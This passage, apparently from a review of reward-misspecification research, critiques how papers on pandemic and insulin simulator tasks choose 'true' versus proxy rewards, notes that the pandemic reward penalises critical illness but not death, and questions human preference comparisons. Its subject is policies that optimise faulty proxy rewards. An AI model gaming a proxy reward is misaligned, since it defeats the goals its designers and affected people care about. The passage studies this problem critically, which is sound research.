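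In this literature, the "true" reward is the one that researchers chose to treat as true. The pandemic reward without political cost is the faulty proxy in the 2022, 2024 and 2025 papers, but the 2026 paper uses it as one of its two true rewards. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues treat the cost of treatment as the true objective for a poorer patient and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues do the reverse. Both versions of the true reward in the pandemic task include a penalty for critical illness but none for death, so a critical patient who dies no longer adds to the penalty.

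Comparisons by real people would be better evidence of what the public values, but the weights would depend on who takes part. Parents of young children and frail older people might judge the same two epidemics differently, and one set of weights fitted to all their answers would hide the disagreement. It is also unclear whether people can choose sensibly between outcomes that could never occur, such as a strict year-long lockdown with more infections than no lockdown.

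People can also judge only the harms they are shown. EARS drops any objective that it cannot compute from the simulator's output. PandemicSimulator closes schools from stage 2 up but doesn't track what children learn, so if the judges see only critical cases and restriction stages, nobody can infer from their answers how much weight they would give to a lost school year.
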